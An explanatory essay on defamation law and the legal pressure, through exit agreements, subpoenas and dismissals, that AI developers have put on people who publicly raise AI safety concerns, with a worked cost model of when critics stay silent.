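# Defamation threats and legal protection for people who publicly raise AI safety concerns

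## How a defamation claim works, and why a threat alone can silence a speaker

Defamation is a false statement of fact, made to a third party, that harms the reputation of a person or company. Libel is its written form. Most legal systems let the injured party sue for money. People who publicly call an AI developer unsafe risk being sued, as any critic of a business does, and some of these developers are among the richest companies in the world. A suit can be a proper response to a false accusation, but it can also silence a truthful speaker, because defending against even a hopeless claim is expensive. For the same reason, a lawyer's letter threatening a suit is often enough to make the speaker stop.

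The speakers fall into five groups. Employees of frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) see test results and safety decisions first-hand, but they have jobs to lose. Former employees have this knowledge and no longer have that job to lose, but they are usually still bound by confidentiality terms and sometimes by a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company even truthfully. In September 2026, for example, a researcher leaving Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accused it of "gambling with our lives". The company answered that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

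Outside evaluators test a developer's models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, often with access that the developer can withdraw. Independent researchers work from public models and documents, so they have no contract to breach, but they usually have no employer's lawyer to call. Advocacy groups and reporters publish criticism as their regular work and are the most likely to have legal advice and insurance. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing safety grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

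### The elements of an American claim

In the United States, defamation is mostly state law, and since 1964 the Supreme Court has used the First Amendment to limit it. Details vary by state, but a claimant has to prove that the speaker made a false statement of fact about them to someone else, that the speaker was at fault, and that the statement caused harm.

The statement must be about an identifiable person or company. "AI companies cut corners" gives no single company a claim, but "This company released its model before finishing the tests it had promised" does, if it is false. The statement must also be false in substance. If a critic writes that a company skipped four tests when it skipped three, courts disregard the error because the accusation is essentially the same. Truth is a complete defence, however damaging the statement. American law also puts most of the burden of proof on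 the claimant. A public figure must prove that the statement is false, and *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986) extended that requirement to private claimants who sue a news organisation over a matter of public concern. The Supreme Court has never settled whether a private claimant who sues an individual blogger must also prove falsity.

Publication means communicating a statement to at least one person other than the claimant. A forum post or an email to a colleague counts. Anyone who repeats an accusation publishes it again, so a newspaper can be liable for accurately quoting a former employee if what the employee said was false.

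Fault concerns how careful or honest the speaker was. A private claimant generally has to show that the speaker was negligent, meaning they didn't take reasonable care to get the facts right, while a public figure has to show much more. Harm is damage to reputation and its consequences, such as lost customers or investors. Courts traditionally presumed harm when the accusation concerned a crime or someone's fitness for their trade. Since the 1970s, a claimant who proves only negligence in a case about a matter of public concern can recover only for actual injury.

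The defence of privilege can protect a speaker from liability for a false and harmful statement because of the occasion on which they made it. Absolute privilege covers testimony in court or before a legislature. Qualified privilege, which a speaker loses by acting with malice, typically covers a report to someone with a proper interest in receiving it, such as a manager or a regulator. Some states give reports to the authorities absolute protection. Reporters also have a privilege for fair accounts of court filings and official proceedings. No general privilege covers a public post. If an employee reports a falsified safety test to the company's board and then puts the same report online, privilege covers the report to the board but not the online post.

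### Public figures and actual malice

L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued The New York Times over a civil-rights advertisement that contained small factual errors, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court threw out the award in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). It held that a public official can recover damages for a falsehood about official conduct only by proving actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Later cases made recklessness hard to prove. The speaker must actually have had serious doubts about the statement's truth, and neither dislike of the target nor a failure to investigate is enough by itself. The official must prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence.

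Brennan reasoned that if critics had to guarantee the truth of every factual assertion, they would hold back true ones too, because they would doubt whether they could prove them in court or fear the expense of trying.

The Court extended the rule from officials to public figures in 1967, as Levy's encyclopedia entry on *Gertz* records, but declined to extend it to private people in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a youth killed by a policeman. A magazine falsely portrayed him as a Communist. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for a five-to-four majority, held that Gertz was a private person and did not need to prove actual malice. Powell treated public figures differently because they can usually answer back through the media and because most of them have sought influence and accepted the scrutiny that comes with it. Some people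 are public figures for every purpose because they are famous, while others are public figures only within a particular controversy that they entered to affect its outcome.

The Supreme Court has not said when a company is a public figure. Lower courts look at how prominent the company is, how much it has sought attention, and whether it had joined the controversy before the critic spoke. A large frontier developer that publishes safety policies, lobbies on AI bills and advertises its caution would almost certainly count as a public figure in a dispute about its safety. It can also reply to critics publicly, as Powell expected public figures to be able to do. Anthropic's spokesperson answered the departing researcher in the press, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the critic Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the exchange with Calvin.

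Courts are less certain to treat a small start-up, a contractor or a mid-level engineer as a public figure. A critic who names an individual employee as well as the company may therefore face a second claimant who has to prove only negligence.

Some Supreme Court justices oppose the actual-malice standard. Alan Dershowitz, who defended President Trump during the 2020 impeachment, sued CNN for $300 million over its coverage of his remarks there (Whitehurst, 2026, *Supreme Court won’t revive Alan Dershowitz’s $300 million defamation suit against CNN*). He lost under the actual-malice standard and asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Sullivan*. The Court needs four votes to hear a case, and on 29 June 2026 it declined to hear this one. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch (*Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc.*, 2026). Thomas wrote that the standard has no basis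 in the text or history of the Constitution, and that the founding generation thought public figures had, if anything, stronger claims than other people. The refusal leaves *Sullivan* binding on every court in the country, though it is not a ruling that *Sullivan* was rightly decided.

The actual malice standard decided Dershowitz's suit against CNN but did little to shorten it. He sued in September 2020, and CNN's victory became final almost six years later. The standard may even lengthen some cases, because it gives claimants a reason to demand drafts, messages and testimony that could show what a speaker knew or doubted. Masnick (2026), in *Supreme Court Decides Not To Destroy The First Amendment Just Yet*, welcomed the Supreme Court's refusal but gave the standard too much credit in calling it the mechanism that "keeps powerful people from drowning critics in expensive litigation".

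### When an opinion is safe

Powell also wrote in *Gertz* that under the First Amendment "there is no such thing as a false idea", but that false statements of fact have no constitutional value. Oxford University Press's edited *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (2013) reproduces the passage. Many lower courts took the remark about ideas as absolute protection for anything that counted as opinion. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), a case about a newspaper column implying that a high-school wrestling coach had lied under oath. The Court held that there is no separate privilege for opinion, but that a statement on a matter of public concern must be provable as false before anyone can be liable for it, at least where the defendant is a media organisation. Adding "in my opinion" to an accusation of perjury changes nothing, because perjury is a matter of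 fact.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion in *Milkovich* still protects "loose, figurative or hyperbolic language", as Annenberg Classroom's summary of the case notes, because readers do not take it as a serious factual charge. Defence lawyers nonetheless greeted the ruling with alarm. Counts and Argentieri, themselves practising lawyers, argue in *Demystifying the Law on Opinion and Embracing Milkovich* that the alarm was unwarranted.

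Whether an opinion is protected in a defamation case depends largely on whether the speaker discloses the facts behind it. If those facts are disclosed and accurate, and nothing important is missing, even a harsh conclusion is protected, because readers can judge it for themselves. A speaker who gives only the conclusion may imply knowledge of damaging facts that readers cannot see, and a court can test whether those implied facts are false.

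A former employee who says "I worked there, and the place is dangerous" implies inside knowledge. Publishing the memo or test result that supports the charge would be safer under defamation law, but the employee's confidentiality terms are likely to forbid it.

### A worked example: "not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. More than 1,000 people had signed it within a week, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). As far as the public record shows, Anthropic has not threatened to sue anyone over the statement, and the suit imagined here is hypothetical. The statement is a useful example because it is short and, like most public criticism, mixes opinion and fact.

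The statement's main charge, that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", is opinion, because there is no agreed measure of safety by which a court could find it false, and the statement gives its reasons in the lines just before. The phrase "reckless attempt to amass power" is rhetoric, which *Milkovich* protects. The claim that Anthropic "races to build" self-improving AI is closer to a statement of fact. "Races" is a characterisation, but it rests on conduct that outsiders can examine. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers point to the company's pitch to investors, which they say presents self-improvement as a core advantage.

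The easiest part to check is the claim that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It refers at least in part to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The new version also moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing a model, from the company's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) openly says of those recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

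Anthropic could point out that a footnote in the old policy already contained an escape clause in case competitors did not keep to similar standards. The company lowered none of its existing protections, and it added regular public reports on risk. Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change and ended with a more favourable one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Informed people can therefore disagree over the word "weakened", though none of this makes it false.

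The word "quietly" is harder to defend, at least if it refers to the February rewrite. Anthropic announced the new version, and Karnofsky published a long post the same day predicting that some people would be upset. Anthropic's web page for the policy also lists the successive versions, several with the changes marked. But a court would probably treat "quietly" as a minor inaccuracy, because the damaging claim is that Anthropic weakened the policy.

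The remaining charge, that the company "lobbied for self-serving regulation", combines a judgement about Anthropic's motive with factual claims about its lobbying that can be checked against the record. Mowshowitz describes a leaked Anthropic draft bill as stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, the proposal it was modelled on, and says it would override a great deal of state law. A critic could fairly base the judgement about motive on that description.

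Even if a court found one of these phrases false, Anthropic would have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that a signatory knew it was false or seriously doubted its truth. That would be close to impossible, because independent analysts had published the same central fact eight months earlier. The result would be quite different if the statement had accused the company of falsifying its test results, because a court can check that charge and the signatories would need evidence for it.

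However, signing the statement arguably counts as publishing it. A company in Anthropic's position could sue a single signatory with no lawyer and no savings instead of the Center for AI Safety.

### The English contrast

Under English law, by contrast, once a claimant shows that a statement is defamatory and meets the threshold for harm, the court presumes it is false unless the defendant proves it is substantially true. England has no public-figure rule, so a famous company does not need to prove actual malice. The loser normally pays most of the winner's legal costs, so losing can ruin a defendant financially, although a defendant who wins can recover most of their own costs.

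The Defamation Act 2013, which governs England and Wales, offsets some of this. A claimant must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to its reputation, and for a body that trades for profit, that means serious financial loss. The Act protects an honest opinion if the statement indicates its basis and an honest person could have held the opinion on the facts that existed at the time. It gives a defence to someone who publishes on a matter of public interest and reasonably believes that publication serves that interest, even if the statement turns out to be wrong. It also gives qualified privilege to peer-reviewed statements in scientific and academic journals, a protection that has no close equivalent in American law.

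Under these rules, a company suing over the November statement would struggle to show enough financial loss, even before the court considered whether the statement was true. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, Anthropic's share sale the day after the statement raised more than $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. An executive whom a critic had named would not face this obstacle, because an individual must show serious harm to reputation but need not show financial loss.

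American critics have two protections against English libel suits that a London-based evaluator or reporter lacks. An English court will hear a claim against someone who lives outside the United Kingdom only if England is clearly the most appropriate place for it. The SPEECH Act of 2010 also bars American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards.

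### What it costs to be right

Under these rules, a careful critic of a large AI developer would usually win a defamation case in the United States and often in England. Such critics still fall silent because even a successful defense is expensive.

A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit brought mainly to burden or silence someone who spoke on a public matter. George Pring and Penelope Canan of the University of Denver coined the term in the 1980s. Because the definition depends on the claimant's purpose, calling a suit a SLAPP accuses the claimant of a bad motive. The term is hard to apply because the strength of a case doesn't establish that motive. A company may sincerely believe in a weak claim or bring a strong one out of spite.

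Such suits produce a chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful speech because they fear legal consequences. Frederick Schauer's classic account, *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), starts from the fact that courts make mistakes and litigation is expensive. Speakers know this and cannot be certain that a court will find their lawful speech lawful, so some people the law is meant to protect keep quiet. Schauer thought it worse to suppress lawful speech than to excuse some unlawful speech, so he concluded that the rules should lean towards the speaker, as the rule in *Sullivan* does.

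A simple inequality captures the decision. The speaker stays silent when

B < q(C + pD)

where B is what speaking is worth to the speaker, q the chance of a suit, C the cost of defending it, p the chance of losing and D the damages after a loss. Take a former employee who values speaking at $20,000 and sees a 10% chance of a suit. The defence would cost $300,000, the chance of losing is 2%, and a loss would mean damages of $1 million. (The figures are illustrative.) The expected loss from damages is 2% of $1 million, or $20,000. With the defence costs that makes $320,000, and a 10% chance of facing it comes to $32,000. That is more than $20,000, so the former employee says nothing, despite a 98% chance of winning.

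Nearly all of the deterrent is the cost of the defence. Even a speaker who was certain to win would expect to pay $30,000, and would still keep quiet. A rule such as actual malice mainly lowers the speaker's chance of losing, so it cannot solve this problem unless it also ends cases sooner.

A threatening letter also raises q in the inequality without changing the merits of the case. The same former employee who would have spoken when the chance of a suit looked like 2% will stay silent once a law firm's letter makes it look like 50%, and the company pays only for the letter. The table compares these cases with a regime in which a court dismisses weak suits early, so that the defence costs $60,000 and the speaker recovers 80% of it, leaving $12,000 to pay.

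| Situation | Chance of a suit | Defence cost after recovery | Expected cost | Speaker who values speaking at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suit seems remote | 2% | $300,000 | $6,400 | speaks |
| Suit seems possible | 10% | $300,000 | $32,000 | stays silent |
| After a threatening letter | 50% | $300,000 | $160,000 | stays silent |
| Early dismissal, suit possible | 10% | $12,000 | $3,200 | speaks |
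| Early dismissal, after a letter | 50% | $12,000 | $16,000 | speaks |

Without early dismissal, this speaker gives up once the chance of a suit passes about 6%. Early dismissal raises that threshold to above 60%. Anti-SLAPP laws are meant to have this effect, though how far they achieve it depends on how they work in practice.

The formula makes the speaker's position look better than it is. Lawyers expect to be paid as the case proceeds, and any recovery of fees comes at the end. Someone who cannot raise $60,000 this year is not helped much by the prospect of recovering most of it in two years. The formula also treats a small chance of financial ruin as equivalent to a certain loss of the same average amount, but most people with a mortgage would consider the risk of ruin worse. It also leaves out discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents and testimony. For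 a reporter or an evaluator, the worst outcome may be an order to hand over messages that identify a source inside the company, because winning the case later would not undo the disclosure.

Insurance has the opposite effect. A newspaper with a libel policy may pay only the first part of its defence costs, so its C is far smaller than a blogger's. But policies have limits, and an insurer may prefer a cheap settlement and a retraction to a long defence of a true statement. The formula also assumes that a speaker makes a single decision, whereas real speakers can publish and then delete the post if they receive a threat. That option makes speaking less risky at the outset, but it also means that threats remove true statements that have already been published, as well as preventing new ones.

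B includes only what the speaker gains. A warning that a model's safeguards do not work may be worth a great deal to its users, to regulators and to rival developers, but none of them pays the former employee's legal fees. So even speakers who calculate accurately will give fewer warnings than the public would want.

### The case for liability

The prospect of a costly lawsuit also deters liars, which is the reason to have defamation law. A developer falsely accused of hiding evidence of danger can lose customers and staff, and the accusation can end the career of an engineer it names. False alarms also take up the limited attention of regulators and the public.

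A dishonest speaker with the same 10% chance of being sued, but a 60% chance of losing if sued, has an expected cost of $90,000, against the honest speaker's $32,000. Liability therefore makes lying more expensive than honesty, but not by much, because both speakers have to pay for a defence. If courts could reliably dismiss weak claims early and let strong ones proceed, the honest speaker's expected cost would fall to $3,200 while the dishonest speaker's stayed at $90,000. On these numbers, protecting critics would not conflict with punishing falsehood. But courts would struggle to do this reliably, because a judge who sees a case early sees little evidence and may dismiss a sound claim before the claimant can find out what the speaker knew.

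Daniel Hemel and Ariel Porat point out in *Free Speech and Cheap Talk* (2019) that listeners have reason to discount everything they hear when speakers can lie without penalty. A speaker who makes a serious accusation under threat of liability is risking money on it, and listeners can take that as a sign of truth. Truthful speakers may then gain from the law that exposes them to suits, because people believe them. Liability therefore raises B as well as the expected cost in the inequality, and it could in principle lead to more true speech.

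*The Case Against Expanding Defamation Law* (2019), by Yonathan Arbel and Murat Mungan, accepts that the law affects how much audiences believe an accusation, but argues that strict liability can therefore harm the reputations it is meant to protect. If it makes people trust accusations more, the false ones that still get through do more damage. This argument supports the idea that some liability makes accusations credible, but it gives a company no reason to want unlimited liability.

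Both papers rely on models of how speakers and listeners behave, and the credibility argument works only if liability falls mainly on false statements. If the cost of defending a suit is the main deterrent, an accusation that survives a legal threat may show only that the speaker had money or insurance. The argument is weaker still for AI safety, because the documents that would settle whether a developer ignored a warning are usually in the developer's hands, and some of the most serious charges concern what a model might do in future, which no court can check. An honest former employee may therefore be no more able to prove a charge than a dishonest one, in which case the threat of a suit deters both about equally.

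## Case reports: legal pressure by AI developers on their safety critics

A brief search found no publicly known case, as of December 2026, of a frontier developer suing a safety critic for defamation or threatening in writing to sue one. The search covered press reports in general and OpenAI and Anthropic by name. It did not cover xAI, Google or Meta separately, or each critic individually, so it may have missed a case.

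The closest case involves Elon Musk personally and is not about AI safety. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing AI developer, xAI. In September 2026, a month before the release of Alex Gibney's documentary *Musk*, Musk's lawyer threatened a defamation suit over the film, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk threatens to sue over Gibney documentary's "space lasers" claim* (2026). The lawyer's letter concerned an interview with a former partner of Musk's about text messages from before the 2024 election.

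OpenAI has gone to court over hostile publicity from Elon Musk, who had sued to stop it from restructuring in a way that would loosen its founding nonprofit's control over its business. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of a relentless campaign that included "press attacks". A federal judge in Oakland, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to dismiss the counterclaims in August 2025. They allege that misleading media attacks and a sham offer to buy the company damaged its ability to raise money, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). The case shows that a developer can sue over what someone says about it without calling the claim defamation, although Musk is a billionaire competitor who can afford any defence.

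Developers often respond to their critics without taking legal action. When the departing researcher accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, the company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, City AM reported. The documented legal pressure on safety critics has come through contracts and court procedure, and the best-documented examples all involve OpenAI.

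### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Talk, but OpenAI Employees Sure Can't*, reported for Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

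Kokotajlo refused to sign. The equity at risk was worth about $1.7 million, according to The New York Times, and made up most of his wealth.

A non-disparagement agreement restricts much more speech than defamation law does. A company suing for libel in the United States generally has to address falsity, fault and harm. A company enforcing a promise not to criticise it has to show only that the person made the promise and broke it. Neither truth nor opinion is a defence, because the promise covers true statements and opinions as well as false statements. If a former employee who had made such a promise accurately wrote that OpenAI released a model before finishing its tests, the employee would win a libel case but could still be in breach of contract.

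The First Amendment protects people less against claims that they broke a promise of silence than against libel claims, because courts distinguish between punishing speech and enforcing a promise the speaker chose to make. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect two newspapers from a source's claim that they had broken a promise to keep his name secret, even though what they printed was true. Legislatures have set some limits on such promises. California, where OpenAI is based, does not let a separation agreement stop workers from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, but this may not protect someone who discloses a rushed safety test, which is often lawful.

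OpenAI also did not need to sue anyone. It controlled the equity, so a former employee who lost it would have had to sue to get it back. The inequality from the previous section still applies, with the loss of the equity replacing the cost of a defence. Even a 5% chance of losing $1.7 million is an expected loss of $85,000, whether or not the former employee's criticism is true. That is more than twice the $32,000 that was enough to keep the former employee silent in the earlier example.

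OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published *Leaked OpenAI Documents Reveal Aggressive Tactics Toward Former Employees* (2024). The documents included company papers signed by Altman that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. She also reported that OpenAI had pressed some people to sign within days and had raised the possibility of excluding them from the sales where staff turn equity into cash. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also agreed not to disparage them.

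In *OpenAI #15*, Mowshowitz is scathing about OpenAI's conduct generally but credits the company with moving quickly once Kokotajlo had made the terms public. But the correction depended on someone being willing to give up most of their savings and on a reporter obtaining the documents.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had never tied them to vested equity and was removing them from its standard agreements. He added that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns.

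In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it concentrates on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

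- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to withhold vested equity in retaliation for it
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff raise such concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

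The signatories did not ask for protection from defamation suits. A company could drop every non-disparagement agreement and still sue a former employee for libel. The last commitment might cover a suit brought as revenge, but the signatories did not say so. A company that believed an accusation was false would be unlikely to see its suit as retaliation.

The next month The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. They alleged that the agreements required staff to waive SEC whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' rights to make protected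 disclosures. The complaint concerned private reports to authorities, so even if it had fully succeeded, it would not have given former employees a right to criticise the company in public.

### The 2025 subpoenas

A year later, OpenAI was demanding documents from people who had never worked for it. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought an OpenAI subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, as Goldman reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). Encode is an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time staff. On 19 August a process server went to Tyler Johnston's home in Oklahoma while he was travelling. Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, Field (2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits disclosed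 subpoenas: Encode, The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

OpenAI issued the subpoenas in Musk's lawsuit. In an American federal case, a lawyer for either side can demand documents from outsiders without first asking a judge. Recipients who object in writing can generally withhold the documents unless the other side persuades a judge to order their release. A subpoena is therefore weaker than it looks, but someone without a lawyer may not know that. Recipients are not accused of anything, so they have no damages to fear, but responding can still mean searching their files, paying a lawyer and possibly exposing confidential sources.

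Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the nine requests to Encode so people could judge for themselves. Mowshowitz reproduces them in full.

| What OpenAI requested from Encode | Limited to Musk, other named parties or a bid for OpenAI? |
|---|---|
| Documents on any role Musk had in founding Encode | Yes |
| Documents on coordination with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute in work concerning OpenAI | Yes |
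| Communications with the same parties about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| Documents on donations from Musk | Yes |
| The identity of every funder, with amounts and dates | No |
| All documents on OpenAI's governance and structure | No |
| All documents on SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | No |
| Documents on Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| Documents on Musk's February 2025 bid, or any other bid, for OpenAI | Yes |

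SB 53, a California law, requires frontier developers to publish safety information and protects some whistleblowers. Encode had worked on the bill, and the legislature was still debating it when the subpoena arrived. Calvin said OpenAI asked for private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

The Midas Project had similar reason to worry about its sources. It had helped produce The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on the company, and its material included confidential conversations with former employees. Johnston said OpenAI was in practice demanding a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

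OpenAI's explanation was that Musk or another competitor might be funding or coordinating its critics. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary described the effort as a way to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. On its website, OpenAI says that journalists have reported a smear campaign led by Musk and his intermediaries. Kwon said that Encode had chosen to support Musk's case by filing an amicus brief (a submission by an outsider to help the court) and had not fully disclosed its funding. He said that subpoenas were routine and that phrases such as "all documents" were standard opening language that lawyers on both sides then negotiate down. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying that it had only commented on harmonising the bill with other standards.

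Part of this explanation is reasonable. OpenAI's counterclaims accused Musk of running a campaign against it, so it was fair to ask in that dispute whether he was paying for campaigns by others. Even Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups, accepted that OpenAI could seek such information from outsiders if its requests were narrow and had some basis. Calvin and Johnston both said they would readily have answered a question about Musk, because he did not fund them. Johnston noted that The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year.

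The explanation does not account for the three open-ended requests. OpenAI had little need to ask Encode about OpenAI's own governance, and a request for a list of every funder goes well beyond asking about Musk. The amicus brief cannot explain the other subpoenas either. According to Page, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, The Midas Project and Ekō had filed no brief in the case, but all had campaigned against the restructuring. Kwon replied that groups such as The Midas Project had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that some had formed suddenly after Musk sued. Johnston answered that The Midas Project was 19 months old and had also publicly criticised Musk's company.

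James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that he could not easily see how the funding question was relevant to the lawsuit. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That is less convincing as a complete explanation because Kwon defended the subpoenas when he could have said that the lawyers had gone too far.

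One of the sharpest criticisms came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that speaking up might put his whole career at risk. Achiam agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but he thought OpenAI could fight Musk with what was already public and should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He called the non-disparagement affair the company's most significant crisis and Kokotajlo's stand heroic.

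No public ruling on any of the nonprofits' subpoenas has surfaced, but the court did limit related requests for evidence. In August 2025 a judge who had earlier allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire it said the court was reconsidering, given how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening", as Field reports. By 29 August a magistrate judge had blocked further demands for evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer and ruled that questions about the offer and Meta's involvement must wait, according to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. That decision weakened the case for some of the requests to Encode.

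OpenAI seems not to have pursued its demands further. Encode refused to hand over documents, and Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI had not replied. Kwon confirmed that the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. Musk eventually lost the lawsuit, according to a headline on Encode's press page.

Resisting still caused problems for Encode and Johnston. Calvin estimated that a lawyer working for free saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, but he called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston avoided producing the full set of documents, but when he then tried to buy insurance against legal claims, every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Johnston later said that making an organisation uninsurable was another way of constraining its speech,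 as Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*.

No insurer has publicly confirmed Johnston's account. It is plausible, since insurers dislike taking on customers who are already in a dispute, and it could be true even if OpenAI did not intend the result. For a small critic, the damage could outlast the subpoena. If a developer sued The Midas Project for libel, the group would have to pay for its entire defence itself.

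The subpoenas did not silence the people known to have received them. Calvin said nothing about the full demands until the governor had signed SB 53, in order to keep attention on the bill. Johnston later discussed the affair at length in *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*, a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which had also received a subpoena. He said the pressure might have worked on him if he had been less experienced or more easily intimidated. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the things that have unsettled nonprofit and foundation leaders about OpenAI. Former employees who had spoken to these organisations in confidence may have the most to fear, and there is no public evidence of whether any of them stopped doing so.

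### A disputed dismissal

Companies can also damage a critic's reputation, which may give the critic a defamation claim. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed the vice-president who led its product policy team in January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. According to the newspaper, she had told colleagues that the company's safeguards against child-exploitation material were not good enough and that it could not reliably keep teenagers away from adult content.

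The newspaper reported that OpenAI's stated reason to her was that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called the allegation absolutely false. OpenAI said publicly that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised at work. It is not clear from the public record which account is right. An employer can have a genuine complaint against an inconvenient critic, and the order of events does not show that the criticism led to the complaint.

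Whether or not the stated reason is true, an accusation of discrimination gives listeners grounds to discount what she later says about OpenAI or safety, and gives prospective employers grounds to avoid her.

A defamation suit would be a difficult remedy. OpenAI's public comment did not repeat the accusation, so she would first have to establish who had told others about it. Qualified privilege usually protects communications among managers who need to know why someone is leaving, and she could defeat it only by showing malice. That protection is justified because people need to be able to report discrimination without fear of a suit, and employers need to be able to act on what they hear.

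The dismissal also makes it riskier for her to speak. She can safely say that she opposed the feature and then lost her job, if both are true. But saying that OpenAI invented a complaint to get rid of her would be a factual accusation, and most of the evidence she would need is in the company's files. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, was in a similar position. OpenAI accused him of leaking information. He said that the document was harmless and that his warnings to the board about security had contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denied.

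### What the known cases leave out

OpenAI's exit agreements show that legal pressure can be common without leaving a public record. The company routinely presented them to departing staff, but the terms forbade people to mention the agreements, so a search in early 2024 would have found almost nothing. Threatening letters can also go unreported. Someone who deletes a post after receiving one has little reason to publicise the letter, and any settlement may require silence.

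The cases that become public are therefore mostly ones in which the threat failed. Suppose ten critics reveal that a company threatened them and that they spoke anyway. If they were the only people it threatened, its threats never worked, but if it threatened a hundred people and the other ninety stayed silent, its threats worked nine times out of ten.

The people who resisted this pressure were also unusual. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose $1.7 million, and Calvin is a lawyer whose organisation found another lawyer to act for free. An engineer who has a mortgage, or whose visa depends on their employer, might well have given in.

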